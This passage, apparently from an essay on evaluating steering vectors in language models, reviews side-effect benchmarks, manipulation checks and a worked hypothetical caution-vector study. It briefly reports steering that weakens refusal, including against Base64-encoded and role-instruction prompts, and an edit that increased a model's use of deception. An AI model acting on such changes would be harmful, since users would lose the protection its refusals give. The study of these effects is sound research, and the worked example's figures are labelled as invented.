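If that is right, the loss of robustness is a failure of specificity but not a failed manipulation check, because it does not show that the vector has the wrong name. A vector that did exactly what its name implies would make the model comply with whatever it represents as harmless, including successfully disguised harmful requests. The developer has a serious safety problem either way, but the fault may lie in the model's recognition of harm rather than in the vector.

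### Side effects across many behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a much wider range. They steered three models with five methods to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and measured the results on 17 datasets covering seven areas of behaviour. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the datasets outside the target area:

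entanglement = √[(1/n) · Σ (yᵢ after − yᵢ before)²]

If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but entanglement is 10. Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling, but the result no longer shows whether each change was an improvement.

Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgements and for social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation. Some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%. Entanglement for reasoning was below 2% in every case, so testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the side effects. The direction of the side effects was also hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

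The broadest comparison of methods, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with concepts and a judge in the style of *AxBench*. It averaged 11 measures of side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, maths, bias and safety, into one score. No activation steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing larger side effects.

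Steering can still reach stronger effects than prompting, at a price. The smaller model's results on English instructions, all on scales from 0 to 2, include these:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR, learned steering at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

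The result does not depend much on how one weighs the side effects. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the share was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to simple vectors, because the researchers applied every single-layer method at layer 20, and other layers might have suited some methods better. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. The task also favours prompting, because the prompt tells the model to include the concept even where it seems out of place, and the judge then rates whether the concept is there. The comparison is reasonable for a developer choosing a tool, but the prompt's high score is weak evidence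 that prompting suits a researcher who wants to change gratitude without asking the model to display it.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pass marks instead of a trade-off. The researchers fixed one steering strength for each method in advance, as a developer would have to in a product. To pass, a method had to control the target behaviour on ordinary inputs, preserve general ability, and keep working when the researchers added role instructions, changed the template or encoded the prompt. The published refusal results cover two methods on four models. Of these eight combinations, none passed the control test, four passed the ability test and one passed the robustness test.

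That one success owes something to the way the researchers scored robustness. They divided the probability of the target answer under stress by the probability on ordinary inputs, and judged each method by its worst case. For the method CAA, the worst case was Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols:

| Model | Unsteered, ordinary input | Steered, ordinary input | Steered, Base64 | Share retained | Verdict |
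|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

Both models ended up near 0.5, about the score that guessing between two answers would give. Gemma passed because its score started lower and had less room to fall. By this measure, a vector with no effect at all could count as perfectly robust. These models may also be unable to read Base64, in which case the failure has little to do with steering. Comparing the steered and unsteered models under the same stress would distinguish a failure of steering from an inability to read the input.

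Ding and colleagues also measured how far steering shifted the models' activations, whether the shift had a consistent direction, and whether it overlapped with directions important for general ability. These measurements don't supply the missing manipulation check, because none of them identifies the concept being steered. Adding the same vector to a layer's activations on every input produces a perfectly consistent shift at that layer, whatever the vector represents.

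### What an average can hide

An average over many tests can hide an important change in one of them. If steering lowers one of the 11 scores used by Yang and colleagues by half its range and doesn't change the others, the average loss is only 0.045. They report the results separately for this reason, and found that methods ranked differently on different side effects.

A single score can also hide what steering changed. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social bias. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, but the aggregate measures concealed this difference.

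A hypothetical score shows how this can happen. Suppose a model completes 100 sentences, and each completion is stereotyped, counter-stereotyped or unrelated to the sentence. The score is the share of completions that are related, multiplied by a balance term. The balance term is 1 if the related completions are split evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped, and 0 if they are all of one kind.

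| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 48 | 32 | 20 | 0.64 |
| Steering reduces stereotypes | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Steering removes unrelated answers | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.80 |

Both vectors raise the score from 0.64 to 0.80, but the second increases the number of stereotyped completions from 48 to 60. A researcher who reported only the score would describe both as reducing bias. Reporting the three counts, which the researcher already has, avoids this mistake.

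### Why a side-effect benchmark is not a manipulation check

Suppose a gratitude vector makes a model more patient and leaves its scores in general knowledge and maths unchanged. The unchanged scores suggest that the vector hasn't damaged the model. But a vector that raised only cheerfulness, politeness or a tendency to agree would probably leave them unchanged too. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for psychologists' checks, is therefore close to 1, and the scores give almost no reason to think the vector raised gratitude rather than one of these other traits.

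The most likely rival explanations for a steering effect involve properties closely related to the target, which tests of distant abilities do not measure. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries and checked whether each vector also affected the other properties. They generally found no such effects, except that a toxicity vector also made the summaries more negative. Toxicity and sentiment are the most closely related pair of the four. Steering sentiment in the same model did not noticeably change toxicity, so a test in that direction alone would have missed the overlap.

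Other studies found effects on neighbouring categories as well:

- *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered stories toward social events. At one strength, the measure for "internal" events fell by 7 percentage points and the measure for changes in the state of the world by 10. At twice that strength they fell by 16 and 24. If the categories compete for space in a story, part of this is simple arithmetic.
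- *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four techniques to ten models and found that reducing one social bias can make others worse.
- Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for other traits can alter refusal, and attribute this to overlap between those vectors and the model's representation of refusal.

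*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a general explanation for why an intervention aimed at one category of behaviour often affects others. Different behaviours share a small number of directions, so a vector for gratitude can affect cheerfulness even if the contrast set is well balanced.

The two kinds of test also treat the consequences of the concept differently. In a side-effect benchmark, any harmful change in another score counts against the vector, but in a manipulation check, some of those changes are evidence of success. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering toward anger made a model's language more toxic. A developer would count this as damage, but if the supposed anger vector had *not* made the model more hostile, a researcher would have reason to doubt that it was an anger vector. Whether a change counts for or against the vector depends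 on what the researcher predicted, which is why Cronbach and Meehl wanted the expected relations stated openly.

Adding more standard tests therefore helps less than choosing tests that distinguish the target from its neighbours. Researchers can also search for changes they did not anticipate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) does this by generating hypotheses about how a model's text has changed and then testing them. After one kind of knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in a model, the method found promotional content and a greater tendency to use deception as a means to an end. Scores based on single-token answers had shown little sign of either change. The examples involve permanent changes to models, but the method could also be used on a steered model, where it might reveal a rival explanation that the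 researcher had not thought to test.

### An audit of eight works

The table below compares eight evaluations against the checks from the earlier sections. The works are an illustrative sample, chosen for range rather than at random. "Yes" and "partly" mark checks that a work reports. A dash does not mean the check was never run, since it may appear in an appendix or another version. The row for *AxBench* relies on accounts by Goyal and Daumé and by Yang and colleagues.

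| Work | Independent readout | Matched null directions | Close-concept measures | Natural-range test | Mediation test | Demand control | Human-validated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues (PsySET) | Yes | – | Partly | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| Siu and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Bas and Novak | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
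| Goyal and Daumé | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ding and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Braun and colleagues (summaries) | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | – | Partly | – | – | – | – | Partly |

PsySET gets a "yes" for an independent readout because its emotion tasks are separate from its tests of how steering affects truthfulness, privacy and fairness. It gets a "partly" for close concepts because the model chooses among several emotions, which shows whether the target emotion ranked first but not how much the others rose. Its word fragments and ambiguous situations also hide the researcher's aim better than a direct question does, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not present them as a control for demand.

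Yang and colleagues include a vector built from randomly divided examples, similar to the scrambled labels described earlier. They tested it over the same range of strengths as the other vectors, but did not match the vectors on off-target KL. Their main baseline is a prompt, which tests whether prompting works better than steering, but not whether the vector's direction matters.

These evaluations rely on the human ratings collected for *AxBench* to validate the judge. Five people each rated 30 steered answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, though neither agreement was strong. Disagreement among the raters also lowers the judge's measured correlation. If their errors were unrelated, the judge would correlate at about 0.58 / √0.57 ≈ 0.77 with the average of a very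 large group. That is adequate for ranking methods over hundreds of concepts, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can tell gratitude from politeness, which the raters were not asked to test.

The columns for natural-range and mediation tests are empty. Most of these researchers varied the steering strength, but they chose the final value by its effect on behaviour or text quality. That effect does not show whether the model ever reaches the steered state without intervention.

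A mediation test needs separate measurements of the concept and the outcome, but most evaluations have only one. *AxBench* rates the concept in the text but measures no separate outcome. Goyal and Daumé measure compliance, but not whether the model regards a request as harmful. PsySET comes closest, since it measures both and covers more than 15,000 configurations of methods and settings. With those data, researchers could see whether the configurations that raise anger most on the emotion tasks also have the largest effect on toxicity. This would fall short of a full mediation test, because stronger steering tends to increase all the measures at once. But if toxicity rose just as much in configurations where the emotion tasks showed no anger, anger would be a poor explanation for the increase.

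Of the missing checks, measures of closely related concepts have appeared most often in recent work, in three of the eight works. All three measure related concepts that matter for safety or text quality. Unlike Cross-Rule Transfer, none of them uses a related concept to test whether the target concept or a rival caused a particular result.

### The evaluators' likely reply

A fair defense of these evaluations is that they were designed to measure control, not to explain it. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals is testing what Schabram and colleagues call a treatment, and does not need to know what the vector represents. Goyal and Daumé's robustness test is far more useful to this developer than a probe for harmlessness. Much of the table is irrelevant to such work, so a row of dashes is not a criticism of it.

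The audit's results would also differ if it included explanatory studies, such as Fan's on gratitude and Sofroniew and colleagues' on emotion vectors, which both report checks on what their vectors represent.

But the reply does not cover every conclusion drawn from the evaluations. Bas and Novak infer from their scores that personality traits are internal dispositions that "appear to be densely represented in the activation space". Their contrast set came from prompts designed to elicit each behaviour, so the vectors may carry an instruction to perform a trait, which a judge who reads only the answers cannot distinguish from a disposition. Ding and colleagues conclude that many vectors work through the immediate prompt and not through a stable internal direction. Both conclusions are about what happens inside a model, so they need the kind of evidence covered in the table.

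A vector's name can make such claims tempting even when researchers are careful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the effects of steering with those of emotions in people, and found that a model steered toward anger was better at protecting private information. They suggest that it disclosed less because it gave shorter answers and was more inclined to refuse. If so, a vector for brevity might protect private information just as well, and the finding would have little to do with anger. PsySET's emotion tasks cannot show whether anger itself caused the improvement, because they would show increased anger either way. Steering the same model toward short, calm answers would test this directly.

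## How would a full check be carried out, and when is it unnecessary?

In an invented study, a researcher adds a "caution" vector to a language model, and the model recommends risky investments less often. The researcher wants to conclude that caution caused the change. The study's numbers are made up, but several of its steps come from published protocols.

### Write down the claim and its rivals

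The researcher claims that raising the model's caution, meaning the weight it gives to what could go wrong, makes it less likely to recommend a risky investment. Other changes could produce the same result. The model might refuse to give advice, or have so little confidence in its own judgement that it avoids recommending anything. It might also use more hedging words such as "may", so that a scorer no longer counts its replies as recommendations.

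The researcher looks for questions on which these explanations predict different results:

| What the vector raises | "Should I put my savings into one stock?" | "Should I move my savings out of one stock?" | A factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | "No" more often | "Yes", as before | No change |
| Refusal | No advice | No advice | Perhaps no answer |
| Low confidence | "Yes" less often | "Yes" less often | Less confident answer |
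| Hedging words | Same advice, more "may" | Same advice, more "may" | Same answer, more "may" |

Questions about moving savings *out* of one stock are especially useful because a cautious adviser should still say yes. The researcher therefore collects 400 questions about risky plans and 200 about protective ones, and sets them aside. For the pilot, the researcher requires caution to rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations and no rival to rise by more than 0.2.

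### Build a balanced contrast set

The researcher writes 400 pairs of short stories about cooking, travel and sport, leaving out money. In one story of each pair, a character thinks through what could go wrong. In the first draft, these careful characters usually called off their plans, so the vector would have contained giving up as well as caution. The researcher rewrites the stories until the unwanted features are about equally common in both halves:

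| Feature | Careful / other, first draft | Careful / other, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Character calls off the plan | 81% / 12% | 50% / 50% |
| Story contains hedging words | 64% / 22% | 41% / 40% |
| Character admits to being unsure | 47% / 18% | 31% / 30% |

People other than the researcher should confirm what the stories are about. In *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, the health communication study, the five researchers independently classified each message by its main concept, then brought in eight outside experts. For the stories here, two readers who don't know the labels pick out the careful story in 96% of pairs.

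Braun first finds how many pairs are needed for a stable vector, then measures how well the individual pairs agree with it, and recommends no particular number of pairs. In the caution study, vectors from two separate halves of the set have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the average pair has a similarity of 0.42 with the final vector. The vector is stable, so the researcher goes on to the pilot.

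### Pilot the vector and measure its rivals

The pilot uses 200 everyday requests, such as help with planning a hike. An outside language model acts as the judge, comparing a steered and an unsteered reply and picking the more cautious one. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the judge should pick the reply steered toward the named state more often than chance, and more often at higher strengths. In the pilot, the judge picks the steered reply 62% of the time at the lowest strength and 82% at the highest, and people who rate a sample of the pairs usually agree with it.

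The text used for a readout can affect the result. Sadeghi and Becker found that one of their sentiment results depended largely on applying the probe to a full review instead of the shorter prompt they steered. The researcher therefore fixes the requests and the scoring instructions in advance.

The researcher has the judge rate caution, uses a word count to measure hedging, and uses a separate set of factual questions to measure how much probability the model gives its own answers. The researcher then expresses every change in standard deviations of the unsteered replies, so that the change in caution can be compared with the other two. The push ratio is the size of the push divided by the median natural difference in the contrast set.

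| Push ratio | Caution | Low confidence | Hedging words | Refusal | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.42 | +0.21 | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | +0.84 | +0.43 | +0.08 | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1.6 | +1.30 | +0.75 | +0.22 | +0.31 | 0.26 |

The vector fails this step because low confidence rises by more than 0.2 at every strength that raises caution enough. Balancing the stories did not prevent this, perhaps because the model associates thinking about problems with doubt. The researcher then subtracts a low-confidence direction from the vector. At a push ratio of 1.0, low confidence now rises by only 0.19, but caution rises by only 0.38, which is too little.

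One option is to stop and redesign the study. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) stopped its preliminary stage before the planned causal part because the model failed a strict behavioural screen, and left the causal test to a later stage. The researcher studying caution instead returns to the original vector and claims only that a vector that raises both caution and low confidence makes the model recommend risky investments less often. The researcher also builds a separate low-confidence vector to find out later how much of the effect comes from caution and how much from low confidence.

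### Fix the strength before looking at the outcome

In another pilot, reading a true story about an accident raises the model's caution by 0.8 standard deviations. The researcher chooses a push ratio of 1.0, the lowest tested strength that raises caution by at least that much. The off-target KL of 0.10 is measured only on neutral prompts, as in SteerCheck, so the financial questions don't affect the choice.

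Testing several strengths on the outcome would also require a stricter standard of significance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at one strength had effects in both directions whose 95% intervals excluded zero, but after correction for multiple tests, both p-values were 0.055. The caution researcher records a single strength before opening the financial questions.

### Compare the effect with null directions

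The replies to the 400 questions about risky plans change as follows:

| | Recommends the plan | Advises against it | Gives no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Steered | 30% | 65% | 5% |

Recommendations fall by 16 points, and refusals account for at most one of those points. On the 200 protective questions, the model recommends acting 91% of the time without the vector and 90% with it. This test follows the Cross-Rule Transfer checklist, which includes steering on tasks the model already does well. The result rules out the explanation that the vector simply makes "no" more likely, but the vector may still lower the model's confidence, because more caution and less confidence could have cancelled each other out on these questions.

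The researcher then needs enough null directions. Luo and colleagues began with 100 vectors in each of three families, then realised that no result could have met their 0.01 threshold, because the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. The caution study uses 320 vectors per family, all matched to an off-target KL of 0.10, and tests them on 100 of the questions. No random vector or vector from the main activation directions does as well as the real one. One vector from scrambled labels does better, but it has a cosine of 0.81 with the real vector. The corrected p-value is 0.009 for each family, so the researcher concludes that the direction matters.

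### Test at natural size

A push ratio of 1.0 is a natural size, but the combination of activations could still be unusual. The researcher therefore copies in activations from new stories about careful characters in some runs, and from matching stories about careless characters in others. The model recommends risky plans 9 points less often with the careful activations. The vector at half strength lowers the rate of risky recommendations by 8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on an extreme push. But the copied activations may carry low confidence as well as caution, so this step can't separate the two.

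### Run the check and the outcome separately

The pilot left out financial questions, so the researcher still has to show that caution rises on them. The researcher copies each run just before the model gives its advice, asks the model in that copy what could go wrong with the plan, and has the judge rate the answer. The researcher uses other copies to measure confidence. Caution rises by 0.80 standard deviations and low confidence by 0.40.

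In an extra set of runs, the researcher has the model list possible problems before it gives advice. The vector lowers recommendations by 23 points in these runs instead of 16, so asking about problems first would have inflated the main result. The researcher keeps 16 points as the estimate and leaves the check out of the main runs.

### Estimate how much passes through caution

The instrumental-variable ratio would attribute the whole effect to caution, giving 16 / 0.80 = 20 points per standard deviation. This estimate is wrong if low confidence also affects recommendations. Regressing the outcome on the caution ratings can also mislead. In some of Han and Lee's simulations, the estimated effect through the manipulation check was negative even though the manipulated state was positively related to the outcome.

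Hauser and colleagues point out that the link between a check and an outcome is only correlational unless researchers add another manipulation to test it. The researcher therefore uses the low-confidence vector, built from questions the model can and can't answer. It raises low confidence by 0.80 and caution by 0.10, and lowers recommendations by 9.5 points. If b₁ and b₂ are the falls in recommendations per standard deviation of caution and of low confidence, the two experiments give

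0.80 · b₁ + 0.40 · b₂ = 16

0.10 · b₁ + 0.80 · b₂ = 9.5

The solution is b₁ = 15 and b₂ = 10. Of the caution vector's 16-point effect, 0.80 × 15 = 12 points pass through caution and 0.40 × 10 = 4 pass through low confidence. The 95% interval for the effect through caution is 8 to 16 points. This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive and that neither vector affects recommendations in any other way.

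The researcher can now report that the vector reduced recommendations of risky plans by 16 points in this model and on these questions, and that caution probably accounts for at least half of the reduction if no unmeasured state contributed. The study doesn't support the original claim that caution was the only reason for the reduction.

### How strong a claim does the evidence allow?

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a ladder that pairs each type of claim with the wording and the evidence it requires, and leaves each field to fill in the details. For steering, the ladder might look like this:

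| Claim | Evidence needed | Caution study |
|---|---|---|
| This vector changes this output | Replies to new questions, with and without the vector | Supported |
| The vector's direction matters | Null directions with the same off-target KL do less | Supported |
| The vector raises the named concept | An independent readout rises | Supported |
| The vector raises only that concept, among those measured | The nearest rivals stay within their limits | Not supported |
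| An ordinary amount of the concept can have this effect | Natural-sized pushes and natural activations work, with rivals ruled out | Partly supported |
| This concept causes this behaviour | Other interventions separate its effect from its rivals' | Supported for part of the effect, under assumptions |
| The unsteered model behaves this way because of the concept | Lowering the concept alone removes the behaviour | Not tested |

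Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why the lower rows need more evidence. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse gives researchers a "control handle", but it doesn't show that the model itself uses an internal variable for refusal. Showing that something is sufficient to produce a behaviour also doesn't show that it is necessary. For example, the model in the caution study might usually advise against risky plans because it has memorised standard financial advice, even though added caution makes it do so more often.

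Joshi and colleagues also had language models compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims used wording, such as "encodes" or "controls", that could suggest more than the method had established. The exact share is uncertain because the main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, flagged 53.5% of the claims but only 41.9% when it repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Joshi and colleagues stress that loose wording does not make the underlying findings wrong.

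### What to report

A reader can judge where a study belongs on this scale if the researchers report:

- the exact claim, the rivals they considered, and the model, layer and strength;
- the contrast set and the features they balanced;
- every measure they took, even if they left it out of the analysis, with evidence that it is reliable and valid, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends;
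- changes in the rivals on the same scale as the change in the target concept;
- the number and type of null directions, their off-target KL and their cosines with the real vector;
- the number of unreadable outputs;
- the assumptions behind any causal claim, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks for;
- failed runs and departures from the original plan.

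### What preregistration adds

Preregistration means recording the predictions, measures, limits and tests before seeing the results. If the researcher hadn't recorded the limit of 0.2, they might have accepted a rise of 0.43 in low confidence after the pilot. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that simulate fluids, is a good example of a precise plan. The researchers trained five new models for the main test and opened each of two sealed datasets once. They had decided beforehand that their steering design would pass if it worked in at least four models, partly pass if it worked in three, and fail if it worked in two or fewer.

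A plan also needs a minimum size for each effect, because trivial differences can be statistically significant in an experiment with many thousands of runs. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) counted a 0.32-point fall in one measure as no effect because it was below the preregistered minimum, even though it was reliably different from zero.

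Preregistration can't correct for a rival that the researcher failed to list. If the caution researcher had left low confidence off the list, the vector would have passed every limit in the pilot at a push ratio of 1.0. Preregistration also shouldn't discourage further analysis. After their preregistered test, Luo and colleagues measured how closely their scrambled vectors resembled the real one. They used the result to explain the verdict more carefully, but did not change it.

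### Cost, and checks on checks

The null directions account for most of the computing. Testing 960 vectors on 100 questions takes 96,000 replies, while all the other steps in the caution study take fewer than 8,000. This is a good reason to run the pilot first, since it revealed the low-confidence problem before those 96,000 replies were generated. Researchers can also reduce computing by scoring a short fixed answer instead of a full reply, provided they confirm that the two agree. Writing balanced stories and finding human raters may take the most researcher time.

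A harder problem is that every check relies on another measure that might be wrong. The caution ratings come from a judge, the evidence that the judge is accurate comes from people's ratings, and someone could then ask whether those people recognise caution. This could go on forever. In *Making inferential leaps*, Gruijters calls manipulation checks a "Band-Aid" and would rather have researchers compare the merits of competing explanations. That suggests another check is worth running only if a plausible result would change the conclusion.

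Suppose a critic says that the judge mistakes low confidence for caution. This mistake would bring caution's share of the effect below half only if it added two thirds of any increase in low confidence to the caution rating. But the low-confidence vector raised low confidence by 0.80 and the caution rating by only 0.10. For the mistake to be that large, the vector would also have to lower true caution by about 0.43. This is possible but unlikely, so another study of the judge is probably not worth its cost. The money would be better spent on testing a rival explanation that nobody has measured, such as a general dislike of the stock market.

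### When is less enough?

A bank may want to use a steering vector to make its chatbot recommend fewer risky investments, without caring why the vector works. Its developers need to test the chatbot on realistic questions, including ones from users who push for a particular answer, and check that it still recommends sensible plans and gives useful replies. They should also test whether a simple instruction works as well. They don't need a readout of caution or an estimate of how much of the vector's effect passes through caution. Comparing the vector with null directions is optional too, because the bank could use a random vector if it worked just as well and did no more harm.

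The drop in confidence still matters to the bank as a side effect, because customers might get vaguer answers about fees, but the bank can check for this by asking the model questions about fees. Calling the vector something like "fewer risky recommendations" would also help, so that nobody mistakes the name for a finding.

Some researchers would apply this standard more widely and judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. This objection matters little while the bank uses the vector only for the kinds of questions it has tested, but it becomes important if the bank starts using it for insurance advice because it considers the model now "more cautious". A cautious model should recommend insurance against a serious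 loss, but a model with low confidence might not recommend anything.
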